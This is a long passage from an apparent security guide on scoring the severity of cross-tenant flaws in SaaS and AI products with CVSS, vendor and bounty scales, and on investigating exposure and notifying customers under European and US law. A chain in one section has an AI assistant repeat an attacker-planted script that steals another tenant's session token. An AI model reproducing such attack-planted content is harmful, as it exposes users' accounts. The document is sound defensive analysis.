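$$\text{Impact} = 7.52 \times (0.56 - 0.029) - 3.25 \times (0.56 - 0.02)^{15} = 3.993$$

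$$\text{Score} = 1.08 \times (3.993 + 3.110) = 7.67$$

That rounds up to 7.7, or High. If the analyst also treats free sign-up as requiring no privileges, exploitability rises to 3.887 and the score to 8.6. Anyone can check these results by entering the values in FIRST's online calculator.

#### Is another tenant's data out of scope?

FIRST's definitions favour a score of 6.5 for this flaw, with Scope Unchanged. One application controls access to every tenant's documents, and FIRST treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) adds that users are not components. An analyst who prefers Changed can cite the same guide, which recognises artificial boundaries that separate components for security reasons. Tenant isolation is an artificial boundary, but in the document service it separates rows in a table rather than components. The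 argument for Changed is much stronger when each tenant has its own container or virtual machine, since the guide treats an escape from a virtual machine to its host as a Scope change.

Published scores reflect different interpretations of cross-tenant access. ZITADEL, an open-source system for managing logins, had a flaw that let a user with a low-privilege token retrieve another organisation's data by supplying that organisation's project number. This flaw is almost the same as the one in the document service, and the security company Intruder's database lists it at 7.7, with Scope Changed. Enginsight's *CVE-2025-13909* lists a score of 4.3 for a login flaw that exposed personal details, such as mobile numbers, across tenants. NIST, the US standards agency, rated that flaw as Scope Unchanged with a low loss of confidentiality.

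Raters who agree on Scope can still disagree about a flaw's impact. Software from WSO2 applied a user's consent for an application in one tenant to applications of the same name in other tenants. WSO2 scored the flaw 3.5, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-13475* (2026), while NIST scored it 7.3, according to Enginsight. Both rated Scope as Unchanged, but WSO2 rated the loss of confidentiality as low and found no loss of integrity, while NIST rated both losses as high.

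An analyst who rates Scope as Changed should name the boundary that failed. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 07/28/2022* (2022) lists corrections that NIST's analysts made to the vendor's scores. They reset a Changed value to Unchanged because they could not identify a security boundary that the attack crossed.

#### Does a free account count as a privilege?

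Version 3.1 points to Low for the document service, because the attacker uses an ordinary user's rights. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) addresses free accounts but doesn't quite settle the rating. The metric doesn't cover how an attacker obtained an account, for instance through a free trial, which suggests Low. But self-service accounts generally don't count as a requirement "if the attacker can grant themselves privileges as part of the attack", which suggests None.

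None fits better when anyone can open an account in a minute without payment or review, because the login then stops almost nobody. Low fits a product that customers can only get through a sales team. Either way, the analyst should explain the choice next to the score.

In many SaaS products, whoever opens an account becomes the administrator of a new, empty tenant. That person controls nothing outside the tenant, so High would be the wrong value for the privileges needed to exploit a cross-tenant flaw. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-15630* covers a flaw that let one organisation's administrator create, change or delete resources in any other tenant. The server checked permission for the identifier in the web address, then acted on a different one in the body of the request. The published vector rates the administrator's privileges as Low, and the score is 9.9. For a different flaw that let privileged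 users alter other tenants' data, WSO2 rated the privileges as High and the score was 9.0, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2025-14561*.

### Subsequent systems in version 4.0

CVSS version 4.0 drops the Scope metric. The analyst instead rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other system the attack harms, called a "subsequent system". FIRST defines a system as computing logic with a coherent function and a set of security policies. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) gives examples of flaws that harm a subsequent system: a flaw in a virtual machine that exposes files on the host, and a flaw in a web application that harms its users' browsers.

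CVSS version 4.0 scores come from a lookup table rather than a short formula. To build the table, FIRST grouped about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets, asked experts to compare the sets with one another, and ranked them using Elo, the rating method used in chess. The calculator looks up the score for a vector's set, then adjusts it slightly for the vector's position within the set.

The choices about boundaries and free accounts lead to these scores for the document service. The rows with wider harm use Scope Changed in version 3.1 and a high loss of confidentiality in both the vulnerable system and a subsequent system in version 4.0.

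| Privileges required | Harm beyond the vulnerable system | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Low | Yes | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| None | No | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| None | Yes | 8.6 | 9.2 |

The same flaw can therefore be rated anywhere from Medium to Critical even when everyone agrees on the facts. The new version hasn't ended the disagreement over tenants either. OSV's *GHSA-cpf4-pmr4-w6cx* (2025) lists another cross-tenant flaw in ZITADEL with a score of 8.7 and no harm to subsequent systems, while ServiceNow scored a flaw in its AI platform at 9.3 and did record such harm.

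When one tenant's administrator impersonates another's, the analyst should score the loss of confidentiality as for any other breach, because the two have the same level of privileges but entirely different data. FIRST's advice on impersonation could seriously mislead an analyst here. The guide states that an attacker who acts as another user with the same level of privileges usually gains no new capabilities, so only the loss of a reliable record of who did what counts as harm. That may be true of two clerks who share the same files.

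FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, which lets readers catch mistakes. There is one in the guide itself, which describes a stolen password as a loss of confidentiality only, but the vector printed beneath records a loss of availability.

### Why 100,000 tenants score no higher than two

The flaw in the document service would get the same CVSS vector and score whether the service had two customers or 100,000. Confidentiality can't be rated above High, and exposing two companies' contracts is enough for that rating, which applies if the attacker gets all the data in the system, or only some of it but with direct and serious harm.

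FIRST deliberately left the number of customers affected by a flaw out of CVSS, along with financial losses and regulatory requirements, and expects organisations to consider these factors separately. The base score, which vendors usually publish, covers properties of a flaw that stay constant over time and across the places where the software runs.

For installed software, it is sensible to leave the number of customers out of the severity score. A flaw in an accounting program is the same in every office, and the analyst who scores it can't know how many offices use the program. Each office can adjust the score for its own circumstances. If the number of customers counted, a flaw's score would also rise whenever the vendor sold more copies.

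The vendor of a hosted service knows how many customers it has, and one attack may reach them all. Customers can adjust the score for their own use, but CVSS 4.0 already gives confidentiality the highest importance by default, so a hospital can't raise the score by declaring its records especially sensitive. Version 4.0 has an optional metric, Value Density, for how much an attacker gains from one attack, and FIRST gives cloud providers as an example of "concentrated" value, but the metric doesn't affect the score.

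*Attacking Cloud Service Providers* concludes that CVSS systematically underrates flaws that break tenant isolation. This matters because organisations act on the score. The payment card industry's security standard, for example, adopted CVSS in 2007 and required merchants to show that their systems had no vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. FIRST could fairly reply that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to judge risk. A vendor that sets repair deadlines by score alone will give the same deadline to a flaw that exposes two tenants as to an otherwise identical one that exposes 100,000.

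### The scales that vendors use

Vendors' own scales depend more on who is harmed, though few take tenants into account either. Microsoft rates flaws from Low to Critical, with separate classifications for online services and AI systems. Under the AI classification, an injected instruction is Critical if it takes another user's data without any action by that user, and Important if the user has to click. Because the test is whether the data belongs to another user, a leak between colleagues can rate as highly as a leak between companies. Some of Microsoft's bounties do single out cross-tenant flaws. In April 2022, it made cross-tenant information disclosure a high-impact scenario for its business products Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, with a maximum award of $20,000.

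Google sets rewards by what the attacker achieves. When it opened a separate programme for AI products in October 2025, it offered base rewards of up to $20,000 for making a flagship product take harmful actions on a victim's account and $15,000 for extracting a victim's sensitive data. It offered up to $5,000 for planting lasting, hidden content in another account's AI context. Google's separate programme for cloud services opened in October 2024 with a top reward of $101,010. A researcher who finds one company's data in another's AI assistant therefore has good reason to ask which programme covers the flaw.

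Bugcrowd rates reports from P1 down to P5, which is mostly for informational reports. Its public taxonomy suggests a priority for each type of flaw, and the vendor can override it. In the 2025 taxonomy, a flaw that let someone view sensitive records by changing a sequential number was P3, or P1 if they could also modify the records. If the records had long random identifiers, the flaw dropped to P4. But the section on AI applications rated any cross-tenant leak of personal data P1. The document-service flaw could therefore be P3 when a tester finds it through the address bar and P1 when an assistant reads out the same documents. Priority doesn't determine the payment either, as the $2,000 paid for the P1 report about ChatGPT shows.

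CISA uses a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which produces an action instead of a score. An organisation answers four questions:

- Has anyone published a working attack or used one?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Does the attacker gain total or only partial control of the vulnerable software?
- How much do the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being depend on that software?

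The answers lead to one of four decisions. Track means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, Track* means also watching it closely, Attend means acting sooner, and Act means acting as soon as possible.

CISA publishes answers to the first three questions for many flaws. For the ZITADEL flaw that scored 7.7, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-32131* shows no known exploitation, no automation and partial impact. These answers lead to Track no matter how important the software is to the organisation. An attacker who reads every tenant's files but can't take over the program may count as having only partial control. For ServiceNow's flaw, CISA's entry in GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) also shows no known exploitation, but it lists automation and total impact. These answers lead to Attend if much depends on the software and to Track otherwise.

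SSVC works well for its main purpose, helping an organisation decide which of hundreds of patches to install first. It is less useful to the vendor of a hosted product, who has to repair the flaw anyway and needs to know how many customers are at risk until then.

### How architecture decides the damage

The strongest evidence that severity depends on architecture comes from one bug in many clouds. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit is software that lets containers use graphics processors, and providers of AI computing rely on it widely. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, describe how researchers at the security company Wiz used a flaw in it to break out of their own containers at more than ten cloud providers. The attack required only control over the container image, which customers of these services normally supply themselves. The talk compared three providers:

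| Service | What the researchers could reach after the escape |
|---|---|
| Azure Container Instances | No other tenant's data |
| Replicate | Limited data; the provider detected the activity |
| DigitalOcean's Paperspace | All tenants' models, secrets and source code |

Since the bug and the attackers were the same each time, the differences must come mostly from what each provider had built around the container. Ben-Sasson and Riancho chose the three services for contrast, so the results don't show how common each outcome is. Replicate's result may reflect its monitoring as well as its isolation. Still, Paperspace and Azure customers could not have learned from a single score for the toolkit how much their exposure differed.

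FIRST's guidance on scoring shared libraries gives a partial answer. An analyst should assume a reasonable worst case when scoring the library, but score each product that uses it separately. A product that never calls the faulty code scores zero. A provider should therefore rate its own service instead of copying NVIDIA's score into its advisory.

*Attacking Cloud Service Providers* makes the same point with two flaws, each caused by a missing check. The first, in a database extension on Amazon's managed database service, let users read files on the underlying machine. Each database had its own machine, so attackers could only read files on theirs. The second, Oracle's AttachMe, exposed other customers' disks across a region. The comparison is slightly imperfect, because the first bug concerned file paths and the second ownership, but the extension flaw would have been far more dangerous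 on machines that customers shared.

Shared credentials can extend the damage. In ChaosDB, a flaw in Microsoft's Cosmos DB database service, researchers escaped from a notebook feature and obtained a certificate for a regional cluster. That cluster managed more than 500 database instances for different customers, and similar certificates gave access to over 100 clusters in several regions. The flaw exposed several thousand customers. The certificates still worked over the internet after Microsoft switched off the notebook feature, so access no longer depended on the original bug.

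### Rating a chain

Attackers often chain together flaws that look minor on their own. *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me* describes such a chain in an AI assistant for managing property businesses.

One flaw was that the assistant's web page converted certain text in answers into live page elements, which could include a script. This was hard to exploit on its own, because victims would have had to type the attacker's strange question into their own chat. The other flaw was a missing ownership check in a separate part of the product. The researcher could overwrite the name of another tenant's business by changing a record number from 4148 to 4149.

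The researcher then put a script in that business name. When the victim asked an ordinary question about the business, the assistant repeated the name, and the victim's browser ran the script. The script sent the attacker a 30-day access token, which the attacker could use to read and change the victim's data. The attacker needed only a free account. The researcher rated the chain Critical.

In CVSS version 3.1, the display flaw would score about 6.1 on its own and the unauthorised edit about 6.5, both Medium. A reviewer who saw only the display flaw might reasonably close it as something users could only do to themselves. Neither score reflects that a stranger could combine the two flaws to take over an account in another company, so the vendor also has to rate them as a chain.

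FIRST advises scoring chained flaws by combining the easiest way in with the worst outcome. In its example, a remote flaw with limited effects scores 6.3 and a local flaw that gives full control scores 7.8. The remote flaw gives the attacker the access needed to exploit the local one, and the chain scores 8.8.

Applying this mechanically to the assistant would overstate the severity. The unauthorised edit needs no action by the victim, so basing the chain's exploitability metrics on that flaw alone would give a score of 9.6. But the script runs only after the victim opens the chat and asks something. The researcher calls this "zero-click" because the victim does nothing unusual, but CVSS 3.1 counts any action the victim must take. With that action included, the chain scores 8.7, or 9.3 if a free account counts as no privilege, so the Critical rating is defensible but depends on sign-up being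 free.

The report should still list the flaws separately, because each needs its own fix. A tenant check on edits would stop outsiders from making changes, but a colleague with permission to rename the business could still insert a script. Fixing only how the name is displayed would still let outsiders change any tenant's records.

A chain should include only steps that the reporter has shown to connect. FIRST gives the example of a web server that reveals an administrator's password. If nobody knows whether the attacker can reach a place to log in, the analyst should score only the exposed password, not a takeover of the server. In a cross-tenant report, the analyst should likewise score only the exposure of a leaked key until the vendor looks up which systems accept it.

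### A severity statement in six parts

Since a score leaves out so much, the reporter and the vendor should write a short severity statement to go with it. For the document service, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tenants reachable | Shown: one, the tester's own second tenant. Inferred: every tenant with documents in the same table. Number: vendor to supply. |
| Kind of data | Any document a customer has stored, including contracts and personal data |
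| Access | Read only. An attempt to edit the tester's own document from the other tenant failed. |
| Effort | A free account and one changed number. Worked on the first attempt. |
| User action needed | None |
| Detectability | The vendor's logs should show one tenant requesting another's document. Customers can't see those logs. |

Keeping the parts of a severity rating separate lets each reader use the ones they need. A hospital will care most about the kind of data exposed, while an engineer deciding whether to switch off a feature immediately needs to know how much effort an attack takes and how many tenants it could affect.

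*Attacking Cloud Service Providers* has a useful procedure for the first part. The analyst finds the component that contains the bug and determines whether it is shared by tenants on one machine, in a regional cluster or across the whole service. The analyst then considers what access the bug gives and excludes any tenants that other barriers protect. The result should be a description that others can check, such as "every tenant in the European region", rather than another score. Outside researchers can rarely see enough of the architecture to finish this analysis, so the vendor has to do it.

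Detectability should have its own entry because CVSS has no metric for it. In 2025 Microsoft repaired a flaw in Entra ID, its login service for organisations, that let an attacker take over any customer's tenant. According to The Stack's *Cross-tenant Azure bug upgraded to perfect 10*, Microsoft raised the flaw's score from 9 to 10 after disclosing it, but even the maximum score doesn't measure how hard the attack was to detect. The attacker requested an internal token in their own tenant, which left no log entry, and an old Microsoft interface then accepted it for other tenants without recording reads. Only changes to data were logged, and those entries made it look as though a human administrator was acting as Microsoft's email service. If a vendor finds no evidence that such a flaw was misused, it still knows very little about whether anyone read the data.

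#### Does this invite inflated claims?

Reporters want attention and larger payments, which gives them a reason to inflate "tenants reachable." Even careful writers can overstate it. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* describes AttachMe as reaching every Oracle cloud customer, but customers with no detached or shareable disks were not exposed.

CVSS doesn't prevent exaggeration, though. Two debatable choices raise the document-service flaw from 6.5 to 8.6, and a reader who sees only the score can't see those choices. In the statement, the same exaggeration would have to be a factual claim, such as "all customers", which the vendor can check against its records. Vendors are tempted to understate the severity, and a separate entry for the kind of data makes it harder for them to describe exposed customer records as a minor loss.

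The labels in the first row are the main protection against inflated claims. "Shown" covers what the tester demonstrated, "inferred" requires a reason, and the number of victims comes from the vendor's count. If the vendor won't provide a count, the entry should stay "unknown". These rules put honest reporters at some disadvantage, because a busy reviewer may pick up a report that claims 100,000 victims before one that lists a single demonstrated victim. Vendors can reduce this problem by counting the victims of every confirmed cross-tenant flaw before they set its final rating or payment.

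The statement also can't replace the score entirely. A vendor with several hundred open reports has to sort them, and a program can't easily sort reports by six short descriptions. The CVSS score is good enough for ordering that queue, provided that any report with confirmed access to another tenant's data goes straight to a person, whatever its score.

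## Finding and notifying the customers who were exposed

After confirming and repairing a cross-tenant flaw, a vendor has to work out which customers to tell and what to tell them. In the document service with the missing tenant check, the flaw exposed every customer with a stored document. Perhaps three of those customers had a document that someone in another tenant opened, and one of the three may later learn that a competitor has its contract. Exposure, access and misuse are separate facts, and the vendor needs different evidence for each. It can determine exposure from its code and settings, and may be able to determine access from its logs. It can rarely find out about misuse, because that happens on other people's computers.

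Vendors' statements often don't distinguish between data that outsiders could have seen, data they did see, and data they misused. A vendor can truthfully say "We have no evidence of misuse" even if a stranger read every document. The word "affected" is also ambiguous. Whittaker (2025), in *Vanta bug exposed customers' data to other customers*, reports that a faulty code change at Vanta, which sells software for proving compliance with security rules, affected fewer than 4% of its customers. That figure could be the share whose data other customers were able to see or the share whose data they did see.

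### Tracing the exposure

The investigation starts with preserving logs, because most systems delete them automatically after a set period. The vendor should turn off that deletion the day a credible report arrives, before anyone has confirmed the flaw.

Engineers then determine when the exposure started and ended. It starts when the faulty code or setting goes live, which may be months before anyone reports the flaw. It ends when the last route to the data is closed, which may be days after the first repair, as with Cloudflare's Containers.

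The next step is to search the logs for the flaw's signature, a pattern that appears when someone uses the flaw and seldom otherwise. In the document service, the signature is a request from a tenant that doesn't own the document:

```sql
SELECT a.time, a.session_tenant, d.tenant_id, a.document_id
FROM access_log a JOIN documents d ON d.id = a.document_id
WHERE a.session_tenant <> d.tenant_id
  AND a.time >= '2026-08-03' AND a.time < '2026-12-01';
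```

This query also finds documents that customers shared on purpose, so someone has to remove those from the results. It misses documents that customers have since deleted, because their rows are no longer in the documents table. An old backup of the table may still have those rows.

Investigators can test their search by checking that it finds the researcher's own requests. If it misses the access the researcher reported, it will probably miss an attacker's too. Once it finds those requests, investigators can set them aside and look at what remains. They should identify the researcher's requests by request ID and time, since excluding everything from the researcher's network address could also hide requests from anyone else who used it. The researcher's requests should stay in the record, because some may have reached a real customer's data.

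The vendor can now list the exposed tenants and note, for each one, whether the researcher reached its data, whether anyone else did, and the dates for which the vendor can't tell.

Replacing exposed passwords, keys and tokens shouldn't wait for that list. A thief who copied a key can keep using it after the flaw is fixed, and those later requests look like the customer's own. The vendor can usually cancel login sessions itself. Keys are harder to cancel, because customers build them into their programs, which stop working if the vendor cancels a key without warning.

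### What "no evidence" covers

Suppose the document flaw was live for 120 days, from August 3 to November 30, and the vendor keeps access logs for 30 days. If the vendor stops deleting logs on the last day of the exposure, it can search only November's logs. A finding of "no evidence of exploitation" would then cover a quarter of the period, because the logs for the other 90 days are gone.

Delay makes this worse. If the exposure lasted $T$ days, the vendor keeps logs for $L$ days, and it starts preserving them $d$ days after the exposure ended, the share it can search is

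$$\frac{\max(0,\, L - d)}{T}$$

provided the logs don't reach back beyond the start. Waiting ten days in this example cuts the share from a quarter to a sixth. Waiting 30 days cuts it to nothing, although the vendor could still truthfully write that it had found no evidence.

A clean search of a quarter of the period should change few minds. Say the vendor thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance that someone had used the flaw, on a single day that could equally have been any of the 120. After finding nothing in November, it should still put the chance at about 16%:

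$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.75}{0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8} = 0.158$$

The search is better evidence against a thief who came back every week, because at least one visit would probably have fallen in November.

The notice to customers should therefore give the dates the vendor searched and the dates for which it has no logs. It could read, "We searched our access logs for November 1 to 30 and found no access to your documents from other tenants. We have no logs for August 3 to October 31 and cannot tell whether anyone opened your documents then."

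Vendors should notify every exposed customer, because a customer who hears nothing can't check its own records or decide whether its documents were sensitive enough to warrant precautions. Vendors may object that most of these customers probably lost nothing and that people who get many such notices stop reading them. That is a reason to call the customers whose data someone reached and send the rest a short email.

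### When prompts and answers are not in the logs

A request for a document normally leaves a record that names the document, but there may be no such record when a language model's answer contains another tenant's text. For example, a bookkeeping mistake in the KV cache happens inside GPU memory, and ordinary request logs don't show whose text a memory page held. Investigators then have to search the answers for other tenants' text, which is possible only if the vendor kept the answers.

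Many vendors don't keep customers' conversations, or keep them only briefly, because customers asked for that. Under a zero-retention setting, a vendor may be able to tell when the fault was active and which customers used the model, but not whose data leaked. This makes the customers who took the most care over privacy the hardest to identify as victims. Where a vendor does keep conversations, privacy limits may still prevent it from searching all of them. Vendors can sometimes produce a count, as Cloudflare did when it identified 155 responses after its Workers AI leak.

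Vendors can reduce the problem by logging the sources of each answer but not their text. For each request, the log would hold the tenant, plus the identifier and owner of every file, passage and cached answer the server used. Investigators could then look for requests where the tenant and owner don't match, as in the document service. This doesn't work for KV cache faults, where the server attributes a page to the wrong tenant, but a check like Cloudflare's page tags could help if the server also logs each mismatch.

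Customers need records too. On June 5, 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported answers that seemed to belong to other people's prompts. According to cside, Anthropic's status page listed "elevated errors" for about three hours and did not confirm a leak. cside argues that a customer that stores no information about its requests and responses can't tell a model error from an answer meant for someone else. Even with those records, the customer would probably need the vendor's help to find out whose answer it was.

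An agent that received another tenant's text could also have copied it into an email, a report or its own long-term memory before anyone noticed, so the first answer may not be the only copy.

### ChaosDB: which customers should Microsoft have told?

Researchers at Wiz first used ChaosDB, the Cosmos DB flaw, on August 9, 2021, and reported it three days later, according to CloudSEK's *Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook ChaosDB Vulnerability Threat Intel Advisory*. Microsoft switched off the faulty notebook feature within 48 hours. Wiz disclosed the flaw publicly on August 26 and says Microsoft notified customers the same day.

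Wiz's *ChaosDB* describes taking customers' primary keys, which let anyone who holds them read, change and delete a database's contents. Microsoft's *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) states that "no customer data was accessed" because of the flaw by third parties or security researchers. Both can be true if Microsoft didn't count the keys as customer data. Wiz also wrote that it had gained "complete unrestricted access" to several thousand customers' databases, but it could have held the keys without opening the databases.

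Microsoft's investigators matched Wiz's report to their internal logs and then widened the search to other activity, including similar past events. They found "no unauthorized access other than the researcher activity". Microsoft gave no dates for the logs, so its customers couldn't tell how much of the exposure the search had covered.

Microsoft and Wiz disagreed about whom to notify. Microsoft wrote to customers who were actively using the notebook feature, or had created an account, between August 7 and 13, the period of the research. BetaNews' *Microsoft Azure found to have the 'worst cloud vulnerability you can imagine'* puts the number at around 3,300, and Wiz puts it at more than 30% of Cosmos DB customers. Wiz wanted all customers to replace their keys, because attackers could have exploited the flaw for months or even years. Since February 2021, every new account had started with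 the feature switched on. It switched off after three days if the customer didn't use it, but an attacker could have stolen a key by then, and the key would have kept working.

Microsoft's shorter list makes sense only if its logs were complete and went back to the start of the exposure. Without published dates, Wiz had the better argument, because changing a key takes a customer some work but far less than recovering from a stolen database. Microsoft did suggest that customers with diagnostic logging switched on check for unfamiliar network addresses, so some of them could investigate for themselves.

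### OpenAI's payment data leak

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' chats. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the leak to redis-py, an open-source library that connected OpenAI's servers to a shared cache of user information. The servers reused these connections, so if a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the next request on that connection could receive the reply. This usually caused an error, but if the leftover reply had the type of data the new request expected, a user could see someone else's details.

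At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a change that caused far more request cancellations. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed payment information of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI thought the number whose data someone actually saw was "extremely low", because another subscriber had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page at the wrong time, but it published no count. The bug existed before the change, and OpenAI acknowledged that payment data might have leaked before March 20, although it had confirmed no cases. The nine hours are therefore the period of greatest exposure, but not necessarily all of it.

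OpenAI identified the affected subscribers by combining several data sources, and contacted them. It did not notify Italy's data protection authority, which stepped in after press reports. The authority counted 440 affected users in Italy. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) recounts the Italian authority's view that OpenAI should have notified the authority of every European country with affected users. OpenAI's failure to notify was one of several alleged violations behind the €15 million fine, of which €9 million was for processing personal data unlawfully.

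The Rome court annulled the fine against OpenAI on March 18 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, and the court held that Italy should then have handed the case over. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the notification rule, so a vendor with no European base can't treat the judgment as permission not to notify.

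### Asana's MCP server

On May 1, 2025, Asana, which sells project management software, launched a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to fetch data from other products. On June 4, Asana itself discovered that the server could expose one organisation's data to MCP users in another, and took the server offline.

Asana notified customers on June 16, according to UpGuard (2025). Until then, its public status page had described the outage as maintenance, according to a copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). The server returned the next day, and customers had to reconnect manually, which let each decide whether to use the feature again.

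TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that Asana put the number of affected customers at roughly 1,000 out of more than 130,000. Asana notified every customer with a user on the MCP server, so the figure probably counts customers whose data could have been seen. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data, and Asana let customers request logs for their own MCP users so they could investigate. In a later quarterly report to investors, Asana said only that some customers' data had potentially been accessible.

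In the notice, Asana also asked customers to review data they had recently received over MCP and delete anything that wasn't theirs. Vendors should include this request whenever ordinary customers may have received the data, because vendors can't delete copies on other companies' systems. The request is hard to follow with AI products because an MCP user may see only the answer that an AI application composed, not the records behind it, and the application may store those records in a chat history on a third company's servers. If its logs were detailed enough, Asana could have made the search much easier by telling each recipient which requests had returned someone else's data.

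### Who has to notify whom

Under European privacy law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles it on the controller's behalf. A hospital that stores patient letters in a SaaS product is normally the controller, and the vendor is its processor. The vendor is also a controller for data it uses for its own purposes, as OpenAI is for its billing records.

| Rule | Who notifies whom | When it applies | Deadline |
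|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Processor to controller | Any personal data breach | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller to the data protection authority | Unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller to the people concerned | A high risk to them is likely | Without undue delay |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Cloud provider to the national response team or regulator | Significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later |
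| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer to the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, then a final report |
| California breach law | Business to affected residents | Unauthorised acquisition of certain personal data | 30 days, with limited exceptions |
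| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Vendor to the health provider, which notifies patients | Breach of unsecured health information | Without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days for each |

#### The GDPR in practice

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, considers a controller aware of a breach once the controller is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data (*Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, 2023). The controller may first investigate briefly, which gives it time to establish whether a model's output was leaked or invented. When the breach happens at a processor, the controller becomes aware when the processor tells it. If the GDPR covered the data in Asana's case, the 72 hours for Asana's customers would have started with the notice of June 16, not with Asana's discovery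 on June 4.

The processor must report even a minor breach to the controller, which then assesses the risk. This suits cross-tenant flaws because a vendor usually doesn't know how sensitive an exposed document is. The vendor can send what it knows at once and add details later.

The EDPB gives an example close to a cross-tenant flaw, in which a web host finds an error in its authorisation code that lets any user see any other user's account details. The host has to tell the affected clients, but if there is no evidence that anyone exploited the error, a notifiable breach may not have occurred. A host that deleted its logs would also have no evidence, so companies that keep poor records benefit from this example unless regulators ask what they searched.

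The EU may relax these rules. Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) describes a plan to extend the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and to require companies to report to regulators only breaches likely to cause a high risk. On October 22, 2026, White reported that the member states had agreed their position and would now negotiate the final text (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). No obligation had changed by November 3, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The package would also let companies report under the GDPR, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act in a single filing (LexBlog, 2025).

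#### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

NIS2 treats SaaS as cloud computing and generally covers providers of medium size or larger. A European Commission regulation of October 2024 defines which of their incidents are significant. If a provider suspects that someone compromised data maliciously, no minimum number of users applies. An accidental incident is significant if it affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. Other triggers include a direct financial loss above €500,000. Asana's incident affected roughly 1,000 customers, less than 1% of its total, so a similar accident could fall below the user threshold even if it exposed very sensitive files.

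The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, such as phones, apps and installed software. Its reporting duties start on September 11, 2026. The Act covers a hosted service only when it is part of such a product, which means that the manufacturer designed the service, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. For example, if a vendor's desktop app stores documents on the vendor's servers, the Act would cover those servers. A product that customers use entirely through a web browser generally falls under NIS2 instead.

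Even for products the Act covers, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it. According to the Act's preamble, flaws found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification.

#### United States

Every US state has a breach notification law, but most cover only listed kinds of personal data, such as a name together with a Social Security or bank account number. A leaked business plan usually triggers none of them, though the customer's contract may require notice. California's law applies when someone acquires the data without authorisation, while New York's also covers access without acquisition. Vendors that hold data for others generally have to notify the data's owner, as under the GDPR. California requires them to do so immediately after discovering the breach.

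HIPAA applies to a SaaS vendor that handles patient information for a hospital or insurer. If someone gains impermissible access to that information, the law presumes a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information was compromised. To show this, the organisation has to consider what the information was, who received it, whether that person acquired or viewed it, and how far the risk has been reduced.

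### Does a researcher's access count as a breach?

The GDPR defines a personal data breach to include unauthorised access, whatever the motive. A researcher who opens a stranger's invoice containing personal data has therefore probably caused a breach in the legal sense, even if the vendor welcomes the report.

Vendors have reasons to resist that conclusion. The researcher reported the flaw, deleted the data and has a reputation to lose, so the harm is likely to be small. If every accidental view of customer data leads to letters from lawyers and regulators, vendors may offer fewer safe harbours, and researchers may omit what they saw from their reports. The Cyber Resilience Act's approach partly supports the vendors, but that Act concerns dangerous flaws in products, while the GDPR protects people whose data someone has already seen.

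Separating the vendor's duties from the customer's resolves much of the disagreement. The vendor should notify the customer whose data the researcher reached, because low risk doesn't exempt a processor from doing so. The customer may then reasonably conclude that one invoice, seen once by a researcher who deleted it, is unlikely to pose a risk. In that case, it records the breach internally and doesn't report it to the regulator. It would seldom have to write to the people named on the invoice. The customer might decide differently if the researcher had seen a folder of psychiatric records.

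Microsoft's handling of ChaosDB fits this approach in practice, though not in wording. The company denied that researchers had accessed customer data, called their activity unauthorised access, and notified the customers whose keys the researchers might have taken.

American law is less consistent. California exempts data acquired in good faith by a business's own employees or agents, provided they don't misuse it or disclose it further. An outside researcher is not an employee, and it is doubtful that joining a bug bounty makes someone an agent. Under HIPAA, the researcher's identity and conduct are factors in the risk assessment, but the organisation has to document why it considers the risk low.

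### The value of a written deletion statement

A written statement from the researcher gives the customer something to base that decision on. For a tester who saw one stray invoice, it could read:

```text
What I saw:    One invoice, apparently another company's, on
               1 December 2026 at 14:32 UTC (request req_8a41d0).
Copies:        A screen recording and the product's chat history.
Deleted:       Both on 2 December 2026, after you confirmed that
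               you had preserved your logs.
Backups:       One laptop backup, which expires on 1 January 2027.
Shared with:   Nobody. I did not enter the text into any other service.
Used for:      Reporting this flaw to you, and nothing else.
```

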